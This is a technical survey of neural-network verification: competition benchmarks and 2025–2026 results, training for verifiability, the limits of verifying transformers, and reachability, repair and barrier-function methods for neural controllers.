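Researchers have to run solvers on trained networks to find out how hard they are to verify. The competition does this under common rules. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. The time limits within a benchmark may normally add up to no more than six hours, so its designer must choose between many instances with short limits and a few with long ones. The benchmark for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, ACAS Xu, has 186 instances at 116 seconds each, which add up to just under six hours. A solved rate therefore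 measures what a tool can decide within a set time, and a longer run might still solve an unsolved instance.

Teams choose one of three equally priced types of rented machine. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer virtual processors and one graphics processor each, with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or an answer of "unknown" scores zero. The best tool on each benchmark then receives 100 points and the others receive proportional scores, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,000.

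Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The main track had 16 benchmarks, which the participants chose by vote, and an extended track had nine more. The 2026 competition had 13 tools from 11 teams, and its main track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table combines the main-track results from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025, under the strict rule for counterexamples, with those from Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

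| Tool | Score 2025 | Solved 2025 | Score 2026 | Solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| Bright | – | – | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| n2v | – | – | 984.5 | 1,677 |
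| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| ACT | – | – | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 254 |

The highest possible score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026, so a higher score in 2026 does not necessarily mean that a tool improved. Seven benchmarks, including the largest image classifier and the vision transformers, moved from the extended track to the main one in 2026 because at least half the participants voted to be scored on them. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that two developers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600.

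α,β-CROWN solved roughly 94 per cent of the main-track instances in 2026, but this figure depends heavily on which instances the designers included. Nearly a third of them, 1,080, come from safeNLP, a benchmark of very small text classifiers.

SuperSimple, a baseline that runs a gradient-based attack and then computes bounds without splitting, helps show how much of the competition is easy. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. Branch and bound therefore helps mainly with proving properties, which a safety argument needs.

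### Solved rates on individual benchmarks

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the 2026 benchmarks. No other tool solved more instances on any of them. The time limits are averages per instance.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Limit (s) | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
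| cersyve, safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 90 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Collins RUL, remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 350 | 45 | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| cGAN, generated road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 1,030 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 95% |
| CORA, image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100, colour photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 80% |
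| Certified training, colour photographs | – | 3,072 or more | 360 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 63% |

Progress is clearest in the ACAS Xu row. When researchers first ran these properties, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 in under two minutes each. The cersyve networks are even smaller, but their properties cover the whole permitted state space of a control system. Three tools decided all 12 instances.

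The high rate for CORA is less impressive, since 127 of the 152 answers are counterexamples and SuperSimple solved almost as many instances, 147. The 80 per cent for CIFAR-100 understates the rate for photographs in general, because the benchmark's designers removed the images that a single pass of CROWN could verify.

Competition teams also tune their tools to the benchmarks, which ordinary users may be unable to do. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. For each network, the main comparison used 100 images whose pixels could change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one of the three GPU tools settled 2,308 of the 2,500 instances with ReLU digit classifiers, but only 128 of the 400 with digit classifiers that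 also used max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. The two groups contained different networks, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

The same study gives a second reason to separate proofs from counterexamples. On ReLU classifiers for colour photographs, the GPU tools settled 2,364 of 2,500 instances, an even higher rate than for digits, but 2,262 of those answers were counterexamples and only 102 were proofs. A tool can therefore settle most instances without producing many proofs if the networks are not robust.

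König also found that the leading tools often solve different instances, so an engineer who runs several can decide more instances than the best tool alone. Competition rankings don't show this because they give only the number of instances each tool solved.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties allow changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. VGG16's first layer has about 3.2 million ReLUs, each of which takes its input from a 3-by-3 patch of the image. Changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of them, and the rest keep their original values. If every pixel can change, all 3.2 million can vary. Proofs for these two cases would have little in common beyond the size of the network.

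The TLLVerifyBench networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero because their designer rearranged a branched network into fully connected layers so that it would work with more tools. Vision transformers are difficult to verify even at around 70,000 parameters.

The number of parameters still affects how much computation and memory each bound calculation needs, but the number of calculations depends mostly on other things.

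**Unstable neurons.** The robustness experiments with MIPVerify showed that the number of unstable neurons predicts running time better than the total number. A benchmark called Relusplitter tests this more directly by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z) is simply z. But z also equals

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

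which contains two unstable neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, the rewritten networks are harder to verify although their outputs are identical, so the difficulty cannot lie in the function alone.

Solvers usually examine far fewer cases than the theoretical maximum. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN on five small image classifiers. The trees had between 163 and 2,535 subproblems, depending on the network. A balanced tree with 2,535 subproblems is only ten or eleven splits deep. Ren and colleagues' own method splits several neurons at once and backtracks if it has split more than necessary, which cut average running times by 17 to 30 per cent. One more level of splitting throughout the tree would more than cancel this saving, because it would double the work.

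**The number of inputs.** In a network with one hidden layer of 300 ReLUs, each neuron switches phase along a straight boundary in the input space. With two inputs, 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, so no more than 45,151 combinations of phases can occur. With five inputs the maximum is about 20 billion. With 300 or more inputs, all 2^300 combinations are possible. This also explains why the NP-completeness proof needs one input for every logical variable, and why control networks with a handful of inputs are good candidates for verification. (A small control network can still be part of a closed loop that is too hard to analyse, because errors can build up from one step to the next.)

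**The size of the region.** For a given network, a larger region widens the range of every neuron's input, so more neurons become unstable. Designers often keep the region tiny for large networks. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot's camera moves much further than that in use. Covering a larger region with many small ones is practical only if the network has few inputs.

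**Training.** Of these factors, training is the only one that engineers can change without redesigning the system.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on training examples. Adversarial training uses an attack to find a harmful change to each example, then reduces the error on the changed example. This usually makes a network more robust, but it can leave many unstable neurons. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the error over the whole permitted region. This bound is usually computed with interval arithmetic because it is fast.

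Interval bounds are loose when neurons' contributions cancel, as they do in the two-neuron network. Training against the bound pushes the weights away from such arrangements. It also tends to keep neurons in one phase. But if the interval bound is the only objective, the network has to give up a lot of accuracy to make it small. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes the two errors:

training loss = (1 − w) × error under attack + w × interval bound on the worst error.

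A larger weight w makes the network easier to verify and usually less accurate.

The certified-training benchmark uses six networks trained in this way. Before the competition, the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, "certified accuracy" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the classification. The permitted change is expressed as a fraction of a pixel's full brightness range.

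| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

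Networks trained only for accuracy have long exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images showing ten kinds of object. Certified training for a change of 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, produces networks that misclassify more than four in ten unaltered images. Ladner and colleagues describe these models as state of the art, so their lower accuracy is not the result of poor training.

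The first two rows show how the verifier's limits can affect such comparisons. The standard-width network has the higher certified accuracy, but if every input that timed out were robust, its accuracy would be 72.6 per cent and the wide network's 74.6 per cent. It is therefore unknown which network is more robust.

Timeouts are much rarer at 8/255 than at 2/255, although the region is larger. This is probably because training for a larger input change does more to tighten the bounds, which makes the resulting networks easier to verify. So the size of a region predicts difficulty only when the network stays the same.

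The designer picked 60 of these instances for the competition. In the earlier run, 18 of them had timed out and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, which explains why only 63 per cent were solved. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples on this benchmark, as many as α,β-CROWN, but did not prove any properties.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, process a sequence of items such as words or patches of an image. Their central operation, attention, multiplies values computed from one item by values computed from another and then applies softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When the input can vary, both factors in each product can vary too. A verifier must enclose the products and the softmax in relaxations, and the errors grow through later layers. Splitting ReLUs does not remove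 these errors, so a solver must also split the ranges of other values.

The two vision transformers in the competition are therefore far smaller than those in ordinary use. They have two and three layers, each with three attention heads, and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training. The networks classify only 60 and 62 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The properties allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds per instance. The designers removed images that simple bounds or a strong attack could settle.

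The cGAN benchmark also includes vision transformers, and its networks have up to 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided 20 of its 21 instances. However, these networks have only five inputs, which vary within small ranges, so the result does not apply to a transformer whose input is thousands of pixels or a long text.

The networks in this benchmark generate an image of a vehicle at a requested distance. Nobody can write "this image shows a vehicle 20 metres away" as a set of inequalities on pixels, so the designers attached a second network that estimates the distance from the image. The property requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance. A proof covers the two networks together, so if the second network's estimates are inaccurate, the property can hold even though the images are wrong.

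Statements about language are harder still to verify. The network to be verified in the safeNLP benchmark is a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 128 ReLUs, although the benchmark is sometimes described as the nearest thing to a verified language model. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. One version of the classifier then decides whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and another recognises medical queries.

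To build a property, the designers take a sentence and generate variants with the same meaning, either by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it. They compute the embedding of every variant and find the smallest box that contains all the embeddings. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

Such a proof covers infinitely many embeddings, most of which probably correspond to no sentence. It does not cover a new rephrasing whose embedding falls outside the box, or how Sentence-BERT computes embeddings. It also cannot establish that a chatbot will answer the question truthfully. Ladner and colleagues suggest using verified classifiers to filter the inputs of larger systems, and a proof about the filter has some value for that purpose.

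Some properties of a complete language model can be stated precisely. For example, an engineer could list the permitted synonyms for each word of a prompt and require that the model's next word stay the same for every combination. With 20 words and five choices for each, there are about 95 trillion prompts, which is too many to test, so a proof would be useful. But the verifier would need to compute useful bounds through every attention layer of a network that may have billions of parameters. Duong, Le and Nguyen's *ZonoGPT* (2026), cited by Ladner and colleagues, attempts to develop a method for large GPT models.

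"The model never gives dangerous advice" is a different kind of requirement, because no known set of inequalities separates dangerous text from harmless text. A second network could classify the text, as in the cGAN benchmark, but the proof would then depend on that network's classifications. The model also generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. An answer of 200 fragments takes 200 evaluations, and each fragment can change everything that follows, so even a proof about every possible first fragment would leave most of the answer unexamined.

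## Safety over a limited time: computing every state the closed loop can reach

A neural network controller works in many steps, and each output affects the next input. A series of commands may take the plant into the hazard set even if each command looks reasonable. Reachability analysis therefore computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the closed loop can be in.

Most controllers are digital, so they compute a command at fixed intervals and hold it until the next update. For each interval, the analysis does the following:

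1. It computes a set that contains every command the network can give for the current set of states.
2. It pushes the current set through the plant's equations, together with these commands, to get a set that contains every possible next state.
3. It checks whether the new set overlaps the hazard set.
4. If it does not, the new set becomes the current set.

If the analysis reaches the time limit without finding an overlap, it has proved the property for that period only. A continuous plant could enter the hazard set and leave it between two updates, so the tools also enclose the states in between. If a property requires the plant to reach a goal instead of avoiding a hazard, the computed set must lie entirely inside the goal set.

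Li and colleagues note that computing the exact next set is generally intractable for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller. The tools therefore compute a relaxation, which is a larger set, and start the next step from that. Any error in one step carries over to all later ones.

### How a harmless system produces a false alarm

Suppose a plant follows the equation x′ = x + u, where x is the current state, u the command and x′ the next state. The controller is u = −0.5x, which a network with two ReLUs computes exactly:

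u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x).

Together these give x′ = 0.5x, so every step halves the distance to zero. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.03125 of zero after five steps and cannot reach a hazard at |x| ≥ 2.

Now suppose a tool analyses the network and the plant separately and finds that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5. Both ranges are exact. Adding them gives a range for x′ of −1.5 to 1.5. But x′ = 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5, and the network gives u = 0.5 only when x = −1. By treating x and u as independent, the tool has made the set three times too wide. The radius of the computed interval grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. After two steps it is 2.25, and the interval overlaps the hazard set.

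A better verifier for the network would not help, because the range of u is already exact. Splitting the starting set only delays the problem. With ten equal intervals instead of one, the computed states stay below 2 for seven steps and exceed 2 at the eighth. In a plant with four state variables, splitting each variable's range into ten intervals would require 10,000 separate analyses.

We can fix this by keeping track of how u depends on x. If we write the starting state as x = s, where s is an unknown number between −1 and 1, then the command is −0.5s and the next state is s − 0.5s = 0.5s. Because both terms contain the same s, they partly cancel, as they do in the real system.

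A tool has to work out this dependence from the ReLUs, which are both unstable. For x between −1 and 1, it can use the bounds that ReLU(x) is within 0.25 of 0.5x + 0.25 and ReLU(−x) is within 0.25 of −0.5x + 0.25. Putting these into the formula for u shows that u is within 0.25 of −0.5x, so x′ is within 0.25 of 0.5x. The radius after one step is then 0.75, which is larger than the true 0.5, but the computed set now shrinks at every step.

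| Step | True radius | x and u treated as independent | Linear dependence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.38 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.59 | 0.24 |

Early closed-loop methods often had large errors of this sort, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). One cause is that engineers used separate tools for the network and the plant, and the dependence was lost whenever one tool passed its result to the other. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) avoids this by using the same symbols, like s above, throughout the loop.

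### What shape should the sets have?

How much dependence a tool can keep depends on the shapes it uses for its sets. The simplest is a box, which cannot express any dependence between variables. In the example, the true pairs (x, u) form a line from (−1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5). The smallest box around this line also contains the point (1, 0.5), which caused the false alarm. Three other shapes are common:

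- A **zonotope** is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own symbol between −1 and 1. In the plane, two vectors give a parallelogram, and more vectors give a polygon with more sides. Zonotopes express linear dependence, and a linear equation turns one zonotope into another without any error. They are always symmetric about their centre, so they cannot represent a triangle.
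- A **star set** uses the same formula but can also put linear inequalities on the symbols. It can therefore represent any flat-sided shape without dents. A tool can cut a star set where a ReLU changes phase and treat both parts exactly, which would give the true radius in the example. But each unstable neuron can double the number of sets.
- A **Taylor model** is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. For x between −1 and 1, for example, sin x is within 0.0084 of x − x³/6. Taylor models can express curved dependence, which makes them suitable for plants whose equations contain sines or products.

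Taylor models can also enclose networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons, as *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) points out. The paper's polynomial zonotopes extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products of symbols, so they can bend. This helps when a car's heading is uncertain. Its possible positions after driving ten metres form an arc, and an ordinary zonotope around that arc also contains positions the car cannot reach.

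Enclosing the reachable states in the wrong shape causes errors even if the tool handles every equation exactly. Suppose the plant turns a square set by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool puts an upright box around the result and starts the next step from that box. Each box's sides are about 1.41 times as long as those of the one before. After eight steps the real set is back where it started, but the computed one is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

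Richer shapes need more computation because each relaxed neuron adds a new symbol at every step. A controller with 192 neurons can add 9,600 symbols in 50 steps. Tools limit the number by merging the less important symbols, which loses some of the dependence again.

### The 2026 comparison of closed-loop tools

Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools performed on 12 test problems, all run on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models for the plant, and it computes linear bounds on the network's output, as α,β-CROWN does. immrax uses intervals and polytopes, and assumes the network updates its command continuously instead of at fixed time steps.

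The table gives the time in seconds that each tool took to prove the property in six cases. A dash means that the comparison contains no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
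| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

The quadrotor is a small aircraft with four rotors and 12 state variables. Its controller has three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and has to bring the aircraft to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds, or 50 commands. The three position and three velocity variables can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach divided this starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the property only when those six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004, a trillionth of the original volume.

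In the navigation problem, a robot has to drive around an obstacle and arrive at a goal after 6 seconds. The problem has two controllers, each with two layers of 64 ReLUs. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. The other was trained robustly, by computing the network's response to a whole set of possible states and adjusting the weights accordingly. Robust training cut CORA's time from 412 to 2.3 seconds, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for the robust controller. The effect was smaller for CROWN-Reach, which needed 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. As with image classifiers, how a network is trained can affect a proof more than its size does.

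No tool solved the docking problem, although the simulations looked safe. A spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that falls with the distance between them:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance,

in metres and seconds. The plant's equations are linear and the network has only two layers of 256 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit itself, because speed and distance are nonlinear functions of the state. The margin is also very small. At the nearest permitted starting point, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396. An error of 2 per cent is therefore enough to cause a false alarm, and the property covers 40 seconds of flight. CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably over that time. JuliaReach did prove the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

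A tick in the comparison's result tables can represent a similarly restricted proof. CORA's proof for a pole balanced on a moving cart covers 40 per cent of the original range in each of four variables, or about 2.6 per cent of the volume. The controller in this problem updates its command every 0.02 seconds, so the network is evaluated 500 times in 10 seconds, and each evaluation can add to the error.

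Violations are often much easier to establish than safety. The double pendulum problem has another controller, described as "more robust", which fails the stricter property it must meet. JuliaReach showed this in 0.4 seconds by following a single starting state, whereas its proof for the less robust controller took 14 minutes and 72 separate analyses.

### The same pendulum with different verdicts

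In another of the problems, a single pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does, but immrax found a violation. When the pendulum starts from the largest permitted angle and speed, it is still outside the safe range after 0.5 seconds.

The tools do not contradict each other, because they analysed different systems. The first three assumed that the network updates the torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, while immrax assumed continuous updates. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, used yet another version, in which the plant also moves in steps of 0.05 seconds:

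x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.05·f(x(k), u(k)).

This is the Euler method, a standard way to approximate a differential equation. The property fails in this version too. A proof for one version cannot replace a proof for another, even though all three have the same network and starting states. An engineer installing the controller on a digital computer would need the version in which the controller updates at fixed times and the plant changes continuously.

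### How large a system can these tools handle?

The controllers in the comparison have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. The airplane controller, which has the most inputs and outputs, violates its property, so the tools only had to find a counterexample. Open-loop verifiers, by contrast, have proved some properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters.

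Year-to-year progress has been slow. The 2026 comparison used the same 12 problems as the 2025 one, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts were essentially unchanged. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 to 14 minutes. Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks, more complicated plants and harder properties for future editions.

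Because the controllers are small, it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the networks. Akinwande and colleagues provide some evidence that most of it comes from the plant in these problems. In one problem, a controller with 500 neurons steers a simple car. Only seven of those neurons were unstable in the first pass of their analysis, and nearly all the error came from enclosing the plant's equations. This could change with larger networks or larger starting sets.

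### Branch and bound over the whole loop

One way to keep all the dependence is to combine all the time steps into a single large problem, with a copy of the network and the plant's equations for each step. Two earlier tools, OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, pass this problem to a MILP solver. They support only four of the 12 cases that Akinwande and colleagues tested, mainly because their encodings require ReLU networks. They are also slow. For the simple car, which has 50 time steps, OvertPoly took over an hour and OVERTVerify took four and a half hours.

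Akinwande and colleagues' own tool, CLIPPER, applies the methods of α,β-CROWN to the same large problem. It encloses each nonlinear term of the plant between two linear functions, as CROWN encloses a neuron between two lines. CLIPPER first quickly computes a separate box for each time step, ignoring the dependence between steps. If one of these boxes overlaps the hazard set, it computes a tighter bound by working backwards through all the earlier steps to the starting state.

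When this bound is still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem. It can split the starting set, a neuron, or the set of states at any step in between. The last option does not exist for a network on its own. If the plant's equations curve sharply at step 15, the tool can divide the states at that step and analyse the remaining steps separately for each part. In tests on two problems, each split into 96 parts, splitting at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, and took 15 to 25 per cent longer. CLIPPER never split a neuron, which again suggests that the plant was the main source of error.

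CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 cases and CORA solved eight. But Akinwande and colleagues counted a case as solved if the tool computed the reachable sets, and the property is false in four of the cases. CLIPPER proved the property in six cases and CORA in five. CORA was faster on the simple car, where CLIPPER took 79 seconds, and on both navigation controllers. On the standard navigation controller, CORA took 265 seconds and CLIPPER took 865. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA was faster because CLIPPER stores its sets as boxes, which are subject to the wrapping effect when the vehicle turns.

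No tool in their tests solved the quadrotor or docking problem. CORA had solved the quadrotor problem in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, but with a continuous plant. All the plants in these tests use the Euler method, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, engineers can look for a more precise analysis or change the controller. Retraining the network changes its behaviour everywhere and may introduce new faults. Blocking the last command before the hazard may be too late, because a car that is already too fast and too close to an obstacle will hit it no matter what its controller does next.

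*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses the failed analysis to find where to intervene. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and give the same command everywhere in a cell. The paper's controllers learn by gradient descent, as ordinary networks do, but can run as digital circuits made of lookup tables. Because the command in each cell is known exactly, the analysis does not have to relax any neurons, and its only errors come from the plant and the boxes.

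ReachECO computes reachable boxes until one of them leads to the hazard set. It then tries other commands for that box. If none is safe, it goes back one step at a time, searching for a command from which the system can stay safe for two steps, then three, and so on. It also records regions from which no available command can prevent a later violation. Different failures may require different commands in the same cell, so a separate solver searches for one set of commands that satisfies all the requirements. ReachECO then changes only the affected cells and repeats the analysis from the earliest step the change could affect.

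If ReachECO returns a controller, that controller is safe in the model up to the time limit. Kresse and colleagues also prove that the method always terminates if the solver finds a consistent set of commands whenever one exists. ReachECO may still return "unknown" when a safe controller exists, because the boxes are too coarse or because it did not try the right commands.

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on a car that has to pass two obstacles. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis failed after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed the analysis. The simulated runs had hardly ever visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the changes removed a rare fault or only a false alarm. A failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent is consistent with 1,000 runs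 without a violation, so a real fault is possible. If it was a false alarm, the repair changed a safe controller unnecessarily, though only in a few places.

They also repaired controllers for spacecraft docking. They used a larger starting set than the comparison does and followed the spacecraft until it docked, which took more than 850 steps. All three controllers passed, in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes. Another had been safe in every simulated run but needed changes in five cells. The third had violated the speed limit in about a quarter of the runs from the starting set, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. The original docking problem remains open because they could not prove that the comparison's tanh network is safe.

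The cruise-control experiments compared ReachECO with further training that rewarded safe behaviour. None of the five retrained controllers was safe in all simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five of its controllers, in about 19 seconds each, when given only the states that counted as a collision. In every case the computed sets of reachable states eventually stopped growing, so the safety guarantee has no time limit.

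## Safety for all time: invariant sets, barrier functions and a drug-dosing example

A reachability analysis normally stops at a time limit, and its proof stops there too. The repaired cruise controllers were an exception because their reachable sets eventually stopped growing. Engineers can aim for such a result directly by looking for an invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. The safety argument then has three premises:

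1. Every permitted starting state lies in the set.
2. No hazardous state lies in the set.
3. From any state in the set, one step of the closed loop leads to a state that is also in the set.

By the first and third premises, the system is in the set after one step, and therefore after every later step. By the second premise, none of those states is hazardous.

The plant and controller from the previous section combine to give x′ = 0.5x, with x starting between −1 and 1 and a hazard at |x| ≥ 2. The interval from −1 to 1 contains every starting state and no hazardous one. One step maps this interval into the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which lies inside it, so checking that one step proves that x never reaches the hazard.

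The check does not need an exact bound. The analysis that kept the linear dependence between x and u showed only that x′ lies within 0.75 of zero, which is enough. Its error cannot build up because the check covers only one step. The analysis that treated x and u as independent gave a bound of 1.5, so it would fail here too.

Most of the work goes into finding a set that satisfies the third premise. Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and the hazard is hitting an obstacle. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop. The set of all states in which the car has not yet hit the obstacle is not invariant, because it includes a car 10 metres away at that speed. A smaller set works if the controller brakes in time:

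distance ≥ speed²/10.

A check can fail because of the chosen set rather than the controller. For example, if a plant rotates every state by 45 degrees around zero at each step, the corners of an axis-aligned square centred on zero leave the square at the first step, but a disc centred on zero maps onto itself.

Disturbances usually require a larger invariant set. If wind or friction adds an unknown w between −0.6 and 0.6 to each step, so that x′ = 0.5x + w, then x = 1 can lead to 1.1, and the interval from −1 to 1 is no longer invariant. The interval from −1.2 to 1.2 is invariant and still excludes the hazard.

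### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A box or a disc rarely suits a real system, so engineers usually describe the set with a function. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state, and the candidate set is the set of states where B(x) ≥ 0. A Lyapunov function V is more like a measure of energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, the state where the system should settle, and positive everywhere else. Its value must decrease as the system moves.

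| | Barrier function B | Lyapunov function V |
|---|---|---|
| Values | At least 0 on the starting set, negative on the hazard set | 0 at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere |
| Discrete time | If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x′) ≥ 0 | V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), with κ between 0 and 1 |
| Continuous time | If B(x) ≥ 0, then dB/dt ≥ −α·B(x), with α > 0 | dV/dt ≤ −κ·V(x), with κ > 0 |
| What it proves | Safety | Stability |

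In continuous time, dB/dt is the gradient of B multiplied by the plant's equation f(x, π(x)), where π is the network. At the edge of the set, where B = 0, the condition becomes dB/dt ≥ 0, so the state cannot leave. Further inside, B may fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero.

For x′ = 0.5x, both B = 1 − x² and V = x² meet the discrete-time conditions. If B(x) ≥ 0, then x² ≤ 1, so B(x′) = 1 − 0.25x² ≥ 0.75. V falls to a quarter of its value at every step, so κ = 0.75.

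The plant that turns states by 45 degrees has a barrier function, 1 − x1² − x2², but its state circles for ever and never settles. A stable system can also be unsafe. Consider the plant

x1′ = 0.5·x1 + 10·x2 and x2′ = 0.5·x2.

The system's state always converges to zero. But if it starts at x1 = 0, x2 = 1, the first step takes x1 to 10, inside a hazard set at |x1| ≥ 5. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, warn that, for this reason, the Lyapunov conditions alone do not ensure safety.

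A Lyapunov function V can still prove safety through its sublevel sets, the sets of states where V(x) ≤ ρ for some number ρ. Because V never increases, such a set is invariant if it lies entirely within the region where the Lyapunov conditions hold. If it also contains the starting states and excludes the hazard set, all three premises hold. Engineers call an invariant set from which the system always reaches the equilibrium a region of attraction. A larger region lets the controller start safely from more states.

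As in reachability analysis, neither time model covers a digital controller completely. The continuous-time conditions assume the controller updates continuously, and the discrete-time conditions need an additional check for the time between updates.

Some engineers prove a weaker condition, called the control barrier function condition, which requires only that at least one permitted command keeps dB/dt high enough. Li and colleagues show how α,β-CROWN can check this condition by testing only the extreme commands, if the command enters the plant's equations linearly. The proof guarantees that a safe command exists in every state of the set, but not that the network will choose one, so a separate program must correct the network's commands while the system runs.

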